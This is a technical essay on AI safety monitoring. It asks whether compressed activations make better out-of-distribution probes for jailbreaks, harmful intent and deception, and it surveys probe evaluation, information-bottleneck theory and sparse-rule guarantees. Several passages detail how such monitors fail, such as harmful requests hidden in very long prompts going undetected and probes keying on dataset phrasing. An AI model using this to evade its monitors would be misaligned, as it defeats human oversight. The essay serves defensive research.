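# When compressed representations make better out-of-distribution monitors than raw activations

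## Activation monitors, compression and changed inputs

An activation monitor is a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a large language model computes internally. Developers build these monitors to flag requests for help with a cyberattack, signs of deception, or conversations in which a bad answer could do serious damage. They need little extra computation because the model has to compute those numbers anyway. Google has deployed such monitors in user-facing versions of its Gemini model, informed by the experiments in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026).

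A monitor is trained on examples that seldom look much like the inputs it receives in use. One proposed remedy is to compress the model's activations before passing them to the classifier. Compression may discard whatever misleads the classifier on new inputs, but it could discard the useful information instead.

### From a prompt to an alarm

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) gave a monitor a message in which a user tells a chatbot that they collected a food delivery through the emergency exit doors, and asks whether that was very wrong. The monitor is meant to detect "high-stakes" interactions, meaning those that might lead to significant harm. The monitored model was Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers. The model splits the message into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector of numbers,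 called an activation, for every token at every layer. At layer 31, where McKenzie and colleagues placed their monitor, each activation has 8,192 coordinates, so a message of 25 tokens yields a table of 25 by 8,192 numbers.

The monitor is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations to detect one property. It needs a single score for the whole message and so has to combine the tokens somehow. The simplest way is to average their activations into one vector x. Other probes use only the last token, or the highest-scoring one, or a weighted average whose weights are themselves learned (an "attention probe"). Logistic regression then turns x into a score between 0 and 1:

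p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is a list of 8,192 learned weights, w · x multiplies each coordinate by its weight and adds up the results, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Training looks for the w and b that minimise the cross-entropy loss over labelled examples, with y = 1 for high-stakes messages and y = 0 for the rest:

−Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

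Many researchers add a penalty on large weights. If p exceeds a threshold τ, the monitor raises an alarm. Depending on what the operator chooses, an alarm may block the request, call in a person, or pass the conversation to a slower and better classifier.

A probe that reads the full vector in this way is a raw probe. Because its rule is linear, training it means choosing one direction in a space of 8,192 dimensions, and the score depends only on x's position along that direction. McKenzie and colleagues' probe raised a false alarm on the delivery message, and the alarm went away when they deleted the word "emergency".

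### Ranking well and alarming well

Most studies grade a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it as a probability:

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

S⁺ is the score of a randomly chosen positive example and S⁻ that of a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.0. The formula has no threshold, but an operator needs one. Operators usually fix a tolerable false-positive rate α, the share of harmless inputs that set off an alarm, and then set the threshold τ so that a fraction α of harmless calibration inputs score above it. The recall at that false-positive rate is the share of positive inputs that score above τ.

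A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss many positives at a low false-alarm rate, even when the inputs have not changed, because AUROC averages over all thresholds while an alarm depends on the highest scores. On a set of high-stakes inputs, Gao's activation probe had an AUROC of 0.94 but caught only half of the positives at a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate.

A change in the inputs can also raise the false-positive rate without changing the AUROC. If w · x + b is larger by the same constant for every message from some new source, perhaps because the messages are more informal, their order is unchanged and so is the AUROC on the new data, but many harmless messages now lie above τ. Something similar happens in practice. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, trained logistic-regression probes on four chat models to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts written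 to get round a model's refusals. They set thresholds for 5% false positives on a curated collection of instructions, but on real users' prompts the rate was between about 12% and 26%. Resetting the threshold on real traffic corrected this but lowered recall. For Llama-2, average recall over twelve families of jailbreak fell from 95% to 71%, and with a 1% false-positive target it was 36%, although the mean AUROC was 0.95.

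Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If a monitor has a false-positive rate p at each check and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Gao points out that at 5% per check, this chance is 40% over ten checks.

A compressed representation might therefore improve the ranking on new data but leave the threshold as unreliable as before. An experiment that reports only AUROC cannot rule this out.

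### Three ways to compress an activation

Projection keeps the position of x along a few chosen directions and drops the rest. If the columns of a matrix V are k directions, the probe takes the k numbers Vᵀx as input instead of the original 8,192. A common choice is the leading principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Projection makes two activations identical if they differ only at right angles to the chosen directions.

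A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates an activation x as a combination of vectors from a large learned dictionary. The encoder computes z = f(W x + c), where f sets most entries of z, called latents, to zero. The decoder multiplies each dictionary vector by its latent's value and adds the results to produce the approximation x̂. This compresses the activation by allowing only a few latents to be active for any one token, even when z is longer than x. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used an SAE with 131,072 latents on Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096 coordinates, so z is 32 times longer than x and could easily hold the whole activation if every latent could take any value. Some SAEs limit the number of active latents directly by keeping the k largest entries and setting the others to zero. The approximation is then a sum of k dictionary vectors (plus a fixed offset), and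 the part of x that this sum misses, x − x̂, is the reconstruction error. A probe that reads only the latents is not guaranteed to recover the information in that error.

Translation into text is the most drastic of the three. A language model writes a short description of what the activation appears to represent, and the classifier receives only that description. Any information the description omits is lost, even if it was easy to detect in the original vector.

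### Kinds of change in the inputs

"Out of distribution" covers several different events, and there is no reason to expect one remedy to suit them all.

Inputs may change in topic or format. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and tested them on very long ones, in which the harmful request sat beside or among whole repositories of code. A linear probe that averages over tokens missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% in long ones, because a few suspicious tokens hardly move the average of a long text. A probe that averaged within windows of ten tokens and took the highest average missed 3% of attacks in long prompts. This fix changed only how the probe combined tokens and did not compress the activations.

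A probe may learn a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the source data it was trained on but not in the target data it is used on. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on one set of malicious prompts and one set of benign ones. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same sets, but with Llama-3.1-8B and one choice of training set, it fell to 29% on HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests. To find out what such probes had learned, they had a language model replace the harmful content of malicious prompts but keep the surrounding wording, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. In one test, the probe called about four fifths of these harmless prompts malicious. When these prompts were rephrased without changing their harmless meaning, it classified 96% of them correctly, which showed that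 it had relied heavily on the way people phrase malicious requests.

Inputs may also combine familiar concepts in new ways. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, study a case where only the pairing is new. The training data contain concepts 1 and 2 together and concepts 2 and 3 together, and the test data contain concepts 1 and 3 together.

Finally, developers often train a monitor on synthetic text because real examples of the behaviour they fear are scarce, then run it on text written by people. This change usually comes with some of the others.

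The size of a change in inputs matters as well as its type. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer was correct, using training data that was progressively further from the test data. They scored the probes from 0 for chance to 1 for a perfect ordering of answers by reliability. For short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a probe on a middle layer scored 0.63 with training data from the same source as the test, 0.46 with a mixture of other datasets that included the same task, and 0.32 with a single dataset from a different task. Linear probes trained afresh on each distribution still did well, so the activations still contained the information, but its relation to the label had changed. Compression has the best chance of helping with this kind of failure, because a better choice of direction could in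 principle have avoided it.

Here, "out-of-distribution monitor" mainly means a classifier that should keep detecting harm, deception or error when the inputs are unfamiliar. The phrase also commonly means a detector of unfamiliar inputs. Tehabsim and colleagues tested one such detector, MTK, which records where a prompt's activations fall among a bank of reference prompts and flags the prompt when that record departs from the benign pattern. Unfamiliar inputs are not necessarily harmful, so a detector of this kind will flag a harmless request in a strange format and may miss a harmful one in an ordinary format. These detectors come up later because the reconstruction error of a compressed representation can serve as one.

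### Holding out whole datasets

Researchers usually test a classifier on a random held-out part of the data. When the data come from several datasets, each dataset appears in both the training and test data, so a shortcut that identifies the dataset works as well in testing as in training. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation avoids this problem. Given datasets D₁ to D_K, the experimenter trains on all except Dᵢ, tests on Dᵢ, and repeats this for each i.

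Fomin did this with 18 datasets containing about 105,000 malicious and benign prompts. A raw probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 with whole datasets held out. Across four models, the drop was between 8 and 16.5 points. Fomin pooled the scores from all the held-out datasets before computing the AUROC, so constant score offsets between datasets also lower it, even though they don't affect the AUROC within each dataset. The benchmark made shortcuts easy because six of the datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely benign, so a probe could classify the prompts in those datasets correctly just by identifying which dataset they came from.

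### Noise, shortcuts and signal

A probe can learn three kinds of pattern: noise, shortcuts and signal. Noise is a coincidence in the particular training examples, so it fails on new examples even from the same source. A shortcut holds throughout the source data but fails in the target data, while signal holds in both. Raw probes are prone to learning noise because they have so many weights. McKenzie and colleagues had about 8,000 training examples, and a linear rule with 8,192 weights can fit almost any labelling of that many points, right or wrong. An ordinary held-out test detects noise but not shortcuts, so leave-one-dataset-out evaluation is needed.

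Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind initially hypothesized that compression would help, because a probe restricted to a few good SAE latents should be less likely than one trained on raw activations to latch onto minor spurious correlations. The opposing hypothesis is that compression removes useful signal. SAEs and principal components are fitted without information about what the monitor is for, so they may discard a faint trace of harmful intent. Smith and colleagues' results pointed toward this second hypothesis. Even a linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructed activations did significantly worse on shifted data than one trained on the original activations.

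Both hypotheses can be true of the same operation. Fomin removed the 16 directions that best distinguished the datasets from the raw activations and repeated the leave-one-dataset-out test. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one held-out dataset and fell by 34 on another, for a net loss of 1.75 points. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The directions that distinguished the datasets evidently also carried some of the evidence of malice. Sparsity alone does not remove shortcuts either. At the same layer of the same model, a classifier predicted the source dataset with 96.6% accuracy from SAE latents and 86.4% from raw activations.

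### The baseline that compression has to beat

Probes on raw activations can transfer to new data, as McKenzie and colleagues' probes for high-stakes situations did. To create the training set, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o generate pairs of high-stakes and low-stakes situations, then write messages that people in those situations might send, in four languages and a range of tones, lengths and styles. They removed examples whose label could be guessed from a single word, such as "minor" or "trivial". They then tested the probes on six outside datasets, including medical notes, conversations about mental health and records of tool use. The attention probe had a mean AUROC of 0.916. Probes on two smaller models reached 0.887 and 0.913, and a classifier built on word statistics did far worse.

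This test may be easier than a real deployment, because GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, so the inputs changed while the definition of "high-stakes" stayed fixed. The probes also did worse than nearly every alternative on the mental-health data. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, against 55% for the best language model used as a classifier. Still, a mean above 0.91 on unfamiliar data is much better than the collapse that Wang and colleagues observed, and the training data probably account for much of the difference. Wang and colleagues gave their probes a single source for each class, so the probes could learn to recognise the source rather than the class, while McKenzie and colleagues deliberately varied the style and removed giveaway words. Smith and colleagues also found that linear probes on raw activations detected harmful intent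 almost perfectly under jailbreaks held out of training.

Researchers should therefore compare a compressed representation with a raw probe trained on varied and carefully filtered data, since almost any method might beat a probe that has learned to recognise which dataset an example came from. Labelling a small amount of target data is also an alternative to compression. McKenzie and colleagues noticeably improved their raw probes by adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the target data.

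## What the information bottleneck says about discarding information

A compressed representation contains no information that the raw activation lacks, so it is not obvious how a probe trained on it could beat a well-trained probe on the raw activation. The usual theoretical answer is the information bottleneck, a rule for deciding which information to discard. The rule justifies compression when the problem is noise, but when the problem is a shortcut, it can keep the shortcut and discard the information that would generalize.

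### No recoding adds information

Mutual information measures how far knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For a representation T and a label Y,

I(T;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|T) = Σ p(t,y) log₂ [ p(t,y) / (p(t) p(y)) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. H(Y) is the entropy of the label, roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find out its value, and H(Y|T) is the average number that someone who knows T still has to ask. A label that is positive half the time has an entropy of one bit. T then carries one bit about the label if it settles it completely, and zero bits if the two are independent.

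Let X be the raw activation and T anything computed from X alone, such as a projection, a set of SAE latents or a written description. The data processing inequality is the theorem that

I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

The data processing inequality applies to random and fixed recodings, in both the source and target data. So if a probe on SAE latents beats a raw probe on new jailbreaks, that cannot be because the latents contain more information about harm.

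But the inequality applies to the best possible classifier, built with full knowledge of how X and Y are distributed. Developers lack that knowledge and fit probes to a few thousand examples, often from the wrong distribution, so a probe on raw activations may learn noise or a shortcut and miss signal that its input contains.

Mutual information also doesn't measure how hard the evidence is to extract. Any reversible recoding leaves it unchanged, so a reversibly scrambled activation carries as many bits about the label as the original, even if no linear probe can read them. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) acknowledge this limitation in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, noting that mutual information doesn't distinguish a simple deterministic rule from an almost random one. A recoding that adds no information in the theorem's sense may therefore help logistic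 regression by arranging the evidence so that a linear rule can use it.

### The bottleneck objective

Engineers traditionally compress a signal by choosing a measure of distortion, such as squared error, and then using as few bits as they can for a given average distortion. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) objected in *The information bottleneck method* that the choice of measure already determines which features survive. A transcript of a speech is far smaller than the recording and preserves the words, but it is a poor compression for identifying the speaker. Principal components and standard SAEs are compressions of the traditional kind, since researchers fit them to reconstruct the activation with little squared error.

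Tishby and colleagues proposed that a second variable, here the label, should define what is relevant. Their method looks for the recoding p(t|x), the probability of representing activation x by code t, that minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

I(X;T) is the number of bits the representation retains about the activation, relevant or not, so a smaller value means a shorter description. I(T;Y) is the number of bits it retains about the label, and it has a minus sign because more is better. The constant β sets how many bits of description one bit about the label is worth. At β = 0, the best recoding maps every activation to the same code, and as β grows, the codes become finer without limit.

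The solution shows which activations end up together:

p(t|x) ∝ p(t) exp( −β D[ p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t) ] )

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and positive otherwise. An activation therefore tends to go to codes whose label probabilities resemble its own. If a formal prompt and a slangy one are each 90% likely to be harmful, they receive the same codes with the same probabilities, so the codes discard the difference in style. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs needs to ignore such differences, provided that the 90% is right. But p(y|x) comes from the source data. Tishby and colleagues took the joint distribution of X and Y as given and left the problem of sampling it to other work, so the objective doesn't account for a second distribution with different probabilities.

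For activations with thousands of coordinates, these quantities are generally too hard to compute. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced them with bounds that a neural network can optimise. An encoder network maps x to the mean and covariance of a Gaussian distribution p(t|x), from which the method draws t at random, and a decoder network q(y|t) predicts the label from t. Training minimises the average over all examples of

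E[ −log q(y|t) ] + γ D[ p(t|x) ‖ r(t) ]

The expression −log q(y|t) is the cross-entropy loss. Lowering it raises a lower bound on I(T;Y), because no decoder can predict the label better than T allows. The divergence measures how far the distribution of codes for one input is from r(t), which is the same for every input (a standard Gaussian in the paper's experiments). Its average over inputs is an upper bound on I(X;T). If every input had the same distribution of codes, T would reveal nothing about which input it came from. The weight γ corresponds to 1/β, so a large γ means strong compression.

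On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this method cut the error rate from 1.38% to 1.13%. The best networks retained between about 10 and 100 bits per image. The error rose sharply once fewer than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits remained, too few to distinguish ten digits. Networks that retained more bits than the best ones overfitted, and the extra information in T improved predictions on the training images but not necessarily on the test images. This is evidence that compression can remove noise, but not that it can remove shortcuts, because the test images came from the same source as the training images.

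### One bit, two signals

Suppose an activation contains just two binary signals and half of all inputs are harmful. The true signal agrees with the label 80% of the time in both the source and target data. The shortcut, perhaps a phrase typical of one jailbreak collection, agrees 95% of the time in the source data but only 50% of the time in the target data, which is no better than chance. For a given label, the two signals err independently.

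A binary signal that agrees with a balanced label with probability a carries 1 − H(a) bits about the label, where H(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a). The true signal carries 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits, and the shortcut carries 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits. Together they carry 0.77 bits, less than the sum because their information largely overlaps.

If T is a single binary value, keeping either signal uses one bit of I(X;T), so the objective is 1 − 0.28β for the true signal and 1 − 0.71β for the shortcut, and the shortcut's is lower at every positive β. Combining the signals into one value does not help, because a T that is on only when both signals are on carries 0.52 bits about the label, less than the shortcut's 0.71. A wider bottleneck can keep both signals, which takes 1.78 bits. If the choice is between keeping nothing, one signal or both, no value of β selects the true signal alone. The objective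 is lowest for nothing when β is below 1.4, for the shortcut alone from there to about 14, and for both above that.

A binary signal that matches the label with probability a has an AUROC of a. A random positive example outscores a random negative one with probability a² and ties with it with probability 2a(1 − a), so the AUROC is a² + a(1 − a) = a. On target data, this is 0.80 for the true signal and 0.50 for the shortcut. A probe trained on both signals in the source data weights each by ln(a / (1 − a)), using its source accuracy, which gives 2.94 for the shortcut and 1.39 for the true signal. Because the shortcut has the larger weight, it determines the ranking whenever a positive and a negative example differ on it. This happens for half of the target pairs, and the probe ranks half of those correctly. When the two examples agree on the shortcut, the true signal ranks them with an AUROC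 of 0.80. The probe's AUROC on target data is therefore 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.65.

| What the probe reads | Bits about the label (source) | AUROC (source) | AUROC (target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| Shortcut only | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| True signal only | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The same amount of compression can therefore raise or lower the target AUROC by 0.15, depending on which bit remains. A developer who compared the two compressed probes on held-out source data would choose the one that lowers target AUROC. The data processing inequality still holds, because a raw probe trained on target data would give the shortcut no weight and also reach 0.80. Dropping the shortcut helps only because it prevents a probe trained on source data from relying on it.

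A compression made without the label does not necessarily keep the shortcut. If each signal takes the values +1 and −1, the first principal component of the source data is their sum, because they have equal variance and a positive correlation. A probe on that sum has a target AUROC of 0.725, better than the raw probe. This is luck, because the component would give the shortcut more weight if the shortcut had a larger scale.

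### Comparing several sources

We can't tell from a single source distribution that the shortcut is a shortcut, but we might by comparing several. Suppose we split the example's source data into two equal collections, and the shortcut agrees with the label 97% of the time in one and 93% in the other. The best weight on the shortcut is then 3.48 in the first and 2.59 in the second, while the best weight on the true signal is 1.39 in both. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses such differences by looking for a representation on which the same classifier is optimal in every training "environment", meaning every separately collected dataset. Of the three representations in the table, only the one that keeps just the true signal meets this condition.

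*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) works out when this rule and the bottleneck each succeed. In its setting, an input is an invertible linear mixture of invariant features, whose relation to the label is the same in every environment, and spurious features, whose relation to the label may change. The goal is a classifier whose worst error over all environments is as low as the label noise permits.

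The paper first considers the case where the invariant features contain everything the input reveals about the label. In its simplest example, the invariant feature determines the label and the spurious feature is a noisy copy of it. A classifier that relies mostly on the invariant feature and a little on the copy makes no errors in training, however many environments there are, so neither ordinary training nor IRM rules it out. The information bottleneck rules it out because representing both features takes more than one bit, while the invariant feature alone takes exactly one and predicts just as well.

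Their theorem extends this to many features under several assumptions. The invariant features stay within bounds, and a gap separates the two classes. Any value that these features take in a new environment has already occurred in some training environment. The spurious features are a linear function of the invariant ones plus bounded noise. Then, among the classifiers with the lowest possible training error, those whose output has the lowest entropy work in every environment, even when the spurious features take values that never occurred in training. Ordinary training and IRM have no such guarantee. The assumption that new values have occurred before is indispensable. Without it no algorithm can guarantee success, because many boundaries separate the training data equally well and disagree elsewhere. (The guarantee that Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*,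 derive from sparse rules also needs an overlap between training and test data.)

The bottleneck alone fails when the spurious features carry information about the label that the invariant features lack. In Ahuja and colleagues' example, the label records whether two coin flips differ, with an error in a fraction q of cases. The spurious feature is a copy of the label whose error rate varies between environments but stays below q. It predicts the label better than the coin flips do and takes one bit instead of two, so the bottleneck selects it, as in the 80% and 95% example. Only the invariance requirement excludes it. For linear regression with features of this kind, Ahuja and colleagues prove that IRM succeeds with or without the bottleneck and that the bottleneck without invariance fails.

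That proof assumes more than twice as many environments as the input has coordinates. For a probe on an activation with 8,192 coordinates, that is more than 16,384 separately collected datasets, while Fomin's large benchmark had 18. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, but no existing collection of monitoring data has close to that many datasets.

The coin flips raise another difficulty for compression because each flip alone carries zero bits about the label. A method that ranks features one at a time and keeps the best would discard both. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) rebuilds the objective around information that features carry only in combination, which it calls synergy.

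To train real networks, Ahuja and colleagues minimise

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ ‖∇Rₑ‖² + γ Var(Φ) ]

Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, and Φ is the network's output. The gradient ∇Rₑ measures how quickly the loss in environment e changes as that output is rescaled, so its square penalises departures from invariance. The variance replaces the entropy, which is hard to optimise directly. The results mostly followed the theory. On coloured digits whose shape contained all the information about the label, accuracy after the colours shifted was 60% with ordinary training, 61% with IRM and 72% with the bottleneck, with or without IRM. On a version where colour carried extra information, accuracy was 17% with ordinary training, 50% with the bottleneck alone, 67% with IRM alone and 68% with both.

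### Later tests of the combination

More recent results are less favourable to compression. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, prove that a representation must preserve all the information about the invariant features to support a classifier that is optimal in every environment. Raw activations meet this condition automatically, but compression can violate it. The paper also proves that the most compressed representation that still fits the training data violates it, unless the training environments are diverse enough or a similarly strong condition holds.

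Their experiment used photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, with one style held out for testing. Raising the weight on the bottleneck from 1 to 100 barely changed accuracy on photographs (97.7% to 97.5%) but cut it on sketches from 82.6% to 44.1%. Sketches have little texture or colour, so the compressed networks had presumably kept texture and colour and lost some of the shape. Across five benchmarks, the bottleneck combined with IRM averaged 62.6% against 63.3% for ordinary training, although it scored higher on three of the five. On Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs, it scored 2.7 points lower, whereas Ahuja and colleagues had found a gain of about four points.

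The invariance penalty may be part of the trouble. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) shows that the widely used version, also used in the formula above, does not reliably produce invariance and can overfit to spurious features. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) stresses that, in text classification, IRM works only if the strength of shortcuts varies across the training environments. If every available collection of malicious prompts shares a turn of phrase to the same degree, comparing the collections will not reveal the phrase as a shortcut.

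The amount of compression is also hard to get right. *Refining the Information Bottleneck via Adversarial Information Separation* (2026) explains that a tight bottleneck keeps dominant features but loses subtle ones, while a loose one lets noise through. Faint evidence of deception would be among the subtle features. Some papers on successors to the information bottleneck report gains. The method in *Learning domain-invariant features through channel-level sparsification for Out-Of Distribution Generalization* (2026) beat ordinary training on medical and wildlife images, but it also mixes styles between images during training, so the gain can't be attributed to compression alone. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) ties the bottleneck to language, which is related to the idea of bottlenecks made of words.

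Compression can apply to the classifier as well as to its input. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The description's length is the number of bits needed to state a rule plus the number needed to encode the labels given that rule, and the second number grows with the number of examples. With few examples, a simple shortcut gives the shortest description. With more examples, a robust rule based on the true signal gives a shorter one, because its greater accuracy saves more bits than its complexity adds. With still more, the shortest description may come from a rule that identifies each example's environment and uses that environment's peculiarities. A preference for short descriptions therefore favours the robust rule only at intermediate dataset sizes.

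They tested this on digits with two additional cues, a colour and a small watermark specific to the environment. They varied the number of training examples and shuffled one cue at a time to see which one a network relied on. The dataset sizes at which networks switched cues correlated at 0.976 with the predicted sizes. Cues in a language model's activations are unlikely to be as cleanly separated as these. Still, the result suggests that a simpler monitor isn't necessarily more robust, because with a small training set the simplest adequate rule may well be the shortcut.

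*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) proves that if all the training data come from one domain, a fully compressed representation retains no information about features that identify the domain but are independent of the class. Detectors often need those features to recognize that an input is unfamiliar.

### Counting the bits

Researchers usually cannot measure how many bits a representation retains, which makes it harder to apply any of this to a monitor. A long dispute about whether networks compress their own activations shows why. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small networks on 12 binary inputs and reported that I(X;T) rose early in training and then fell slowly for most of it. They credited this fall with much of the networks' ability to generalise. In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment with ReLUs, a more widely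 used type of unit, and the fall disappeared. They also found networks that generalised without compressing and networks that compressed without generalising. When they included inputs irrelevant to the task, information about those inputs did decline, even while information about the input as a whole increased.

Part of the problem was how mutual information was measured. A network without internal noise computes its activations as a fixed function of the input. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that for the kind of units in the original experiment, this makes I(X;T) infinite if the inputs vary continuously and constant if they are discrete, whatever the network has learned. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had obtained changing values by sorting each unit's output into 30 bins. With much narrower bins, the estimate approaches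 12 bits, the full entropy of the inputs, throughout training. The changes seen with wide bins came from activations of same-class inputs clustering together, not from a loss of mutual information. Adding noise to the units makes the quantity meaningful, but the number of samples needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

*Learning is Forgetting* (2026) has since extended the theory to language models. It reports that representations in OLMo2 7B, an open model, first expanded during pre-training and then slowly approached the bottleneck's optimum, and that models closer to the optimum tended to score better on six benchmarks. This correlation concerns the general ability of whole models, so a developer can't use it to decide whether to compress an activation further before giving it to a probe.

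Prompts are discrete, so the problem that Goldfeld and colleagues identified applies to monitors too. In exact arithmetic, projecting the activations of a million different prompts onto one randomly chosen direction almost always gives each prompt its own number. Measured by mutual information, the projection has discarded nothing, yet a linear probe on that number may do no better than guessing. Any figure for how many bits a projection or an SAE retains therefore depends on an assumed bin width or noise level. The number of directions or active latents is easier to state, but it does not show whether the retained information is signal or shortcut.

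## When sparse or low-dimensional rules are guaranteed to transfer

Aaronson and colleagues prove that a rule which reads few features and fits enough training data also works on differently distributed data, provided that the two distributions agree on a small set of features. Everything else about the inputs may change. The result seems to suit a monitor that reads 20 of 131,072 SAE latents, but the condition on the distributions is demanding.

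### Rules that agree on all the training data

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the underlying problem in 1946. Suppose every emerald examined before some future time t is green. Call a thing "grue" if it is examined before t and is green, or if it is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined before t is then both green and grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but if all emeralds are grue, those first examined after t will be blue.

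Aaronson and colleagues restate the puzzle for an image classifier. Someone trains a network to tell cats from dogs on photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. Let x be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let y be 0 for a red pixel and 1 for a yellow one. The rules x and x ⊕ y (exclusive or, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1) give the same answer on every training photograph. On photographs with a yellow pixel, x ⊕ y labels every cat a dog and every dog a cat. Collecting more photographs with red pixels would not distinguish the rules, so the choice between them has to depend on something other than the data.

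The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* entry explains how Goodman showed that a rule's simplicity depends on the vocabulary used to state it, which is a problem for using simplicity to identify the rules that transfer. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before t and green otherwise. In a language whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen", "green" needs a definition that mentions t. Goodman concluded that people are right to prefer "green" because they have used it in many more past predictions.

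Aaronson and colleagues instead assume that experience comes already divided into distinguished features, and they prefer rules that depend on as few of them as possible. If the features are the time and whether the stone is an emerald, the green rule uses one feature and the grue rule uses two. Goodman's point still applies, because the preference depends on the list of features. A developer who trains a sparse probe on SAE latents uses the SAE's dictionary as that list.

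### The theorem and its proof

Each input has n features, and a rule is k-sparse if it depends on at most k of them. The theorem assumes that the true rule, f, is k-sparse. The learned rule is h, and A is the set of features that f or h depends on. D is the source distribution, D′ is the target distribution, and D_A is the joint distribution of the features in A under D.

The theorem measures the flexibility of a class of rules by its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. For linear rules on k features, with a constant term, it is k + 1. Suppose the training set contains

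m ≥ C · [(d + k log n) / ε] · log(1/(δε))

examples, where d is the VC dimension of the permitted rules once the k features are fixed and C is an unspecified constant. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every k-sparse rule h that classifies all the training examples correctly satisfies

Pr_D′[h(x) = f(x)] ≥ 1 − ε

for every target distribution with D′_A = D_A. The term k log n is the price of searching for the right features, since there are at most nᵏ ways to choose them. It grows slowly, and squaring the number of available features only doubles it.

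The key step of the proof is short. Whether h and f disagree on an input depends only on the features in A, so

Pr_D′[h ≠ f] = Pr_D′_A[h ≠ f] = Pr_D_A[h ≠ f] = Pr_D[h ≠ f]

The middle equality holds by the matching assumption, and the outer two hold because neither rule depends on anything outside A. The target error therefore equals the source error, which a classical result from 1989 bounds for any rule that fits enough examples. The learner doesn't need to know which features f uses. Since h and f use at most k features each, the two distributions have to match on at most 2k features.

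For transfer to be guaranteed, the training and target distributions must match on more than the features of the true rule. Suppose the true rule is f(x) = x₁ and x₂ = 0 throughout training. The rule x₁ ⊕ x₂ fits every training example. If x₂ = 1 throughout the target data, this rule is always wrong there, even though the distribution of x₁ has not changed.

Limiting rules to one feature would exclude x₁ ⊕ x₂, but a probe could still learn a shortcut that uses the wrong feature, if that feature is predictive enough in the source data. Suppose x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ in the source data and a coin flip in the target data. The rule h(x) = x₂ is then as sparse as the true rule and fits the training data perfectly, but it is right only half the time on the target data.

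### Approximate matching and noisy labels

Two real distributions never match exactly, even on a few features. To allow for this, Aaronson and colleagues use the weight ratio from *Domain adaptation* (2012), in which Ben-David, Shalev-Shwartz and Urner asked whether a larger sample from the wrong distribution can substitute for one from the right distribution. The ratio is

ρ(ε) = inf { Pr_D[E] / Pr_D′[E] : Pr_D′[E] ≥ ε }

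where E ranges over all events. It measures how rare in the source data something common in the target data can be. If some combination of latents occurs in 10% of target messages but only 2% of source messages, the ratio is at most 0.2 for any ε up to 0.1. When the ratio on the features in A is at least r, the guarantee still holds, but ε in the sample size becomes rε. With r = 0.2, the developer needs at least five times as many examples. If the combination never occurs in the source data, the ratio is zero and no number of examples is enough.

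The version for noisy labels drops the assumption that some sparse rule is perfect. Let opt be the lowest source error of any k-sparse rule. Let f* be the k-sparse rule with the lowest sum of source and target error, and let λ be that sum. If h has the lowest training error of all k-sparse rules, and the ratio on the features of h and f* is at least r, then

target error of h ≤ (opt + λ)/r + ε

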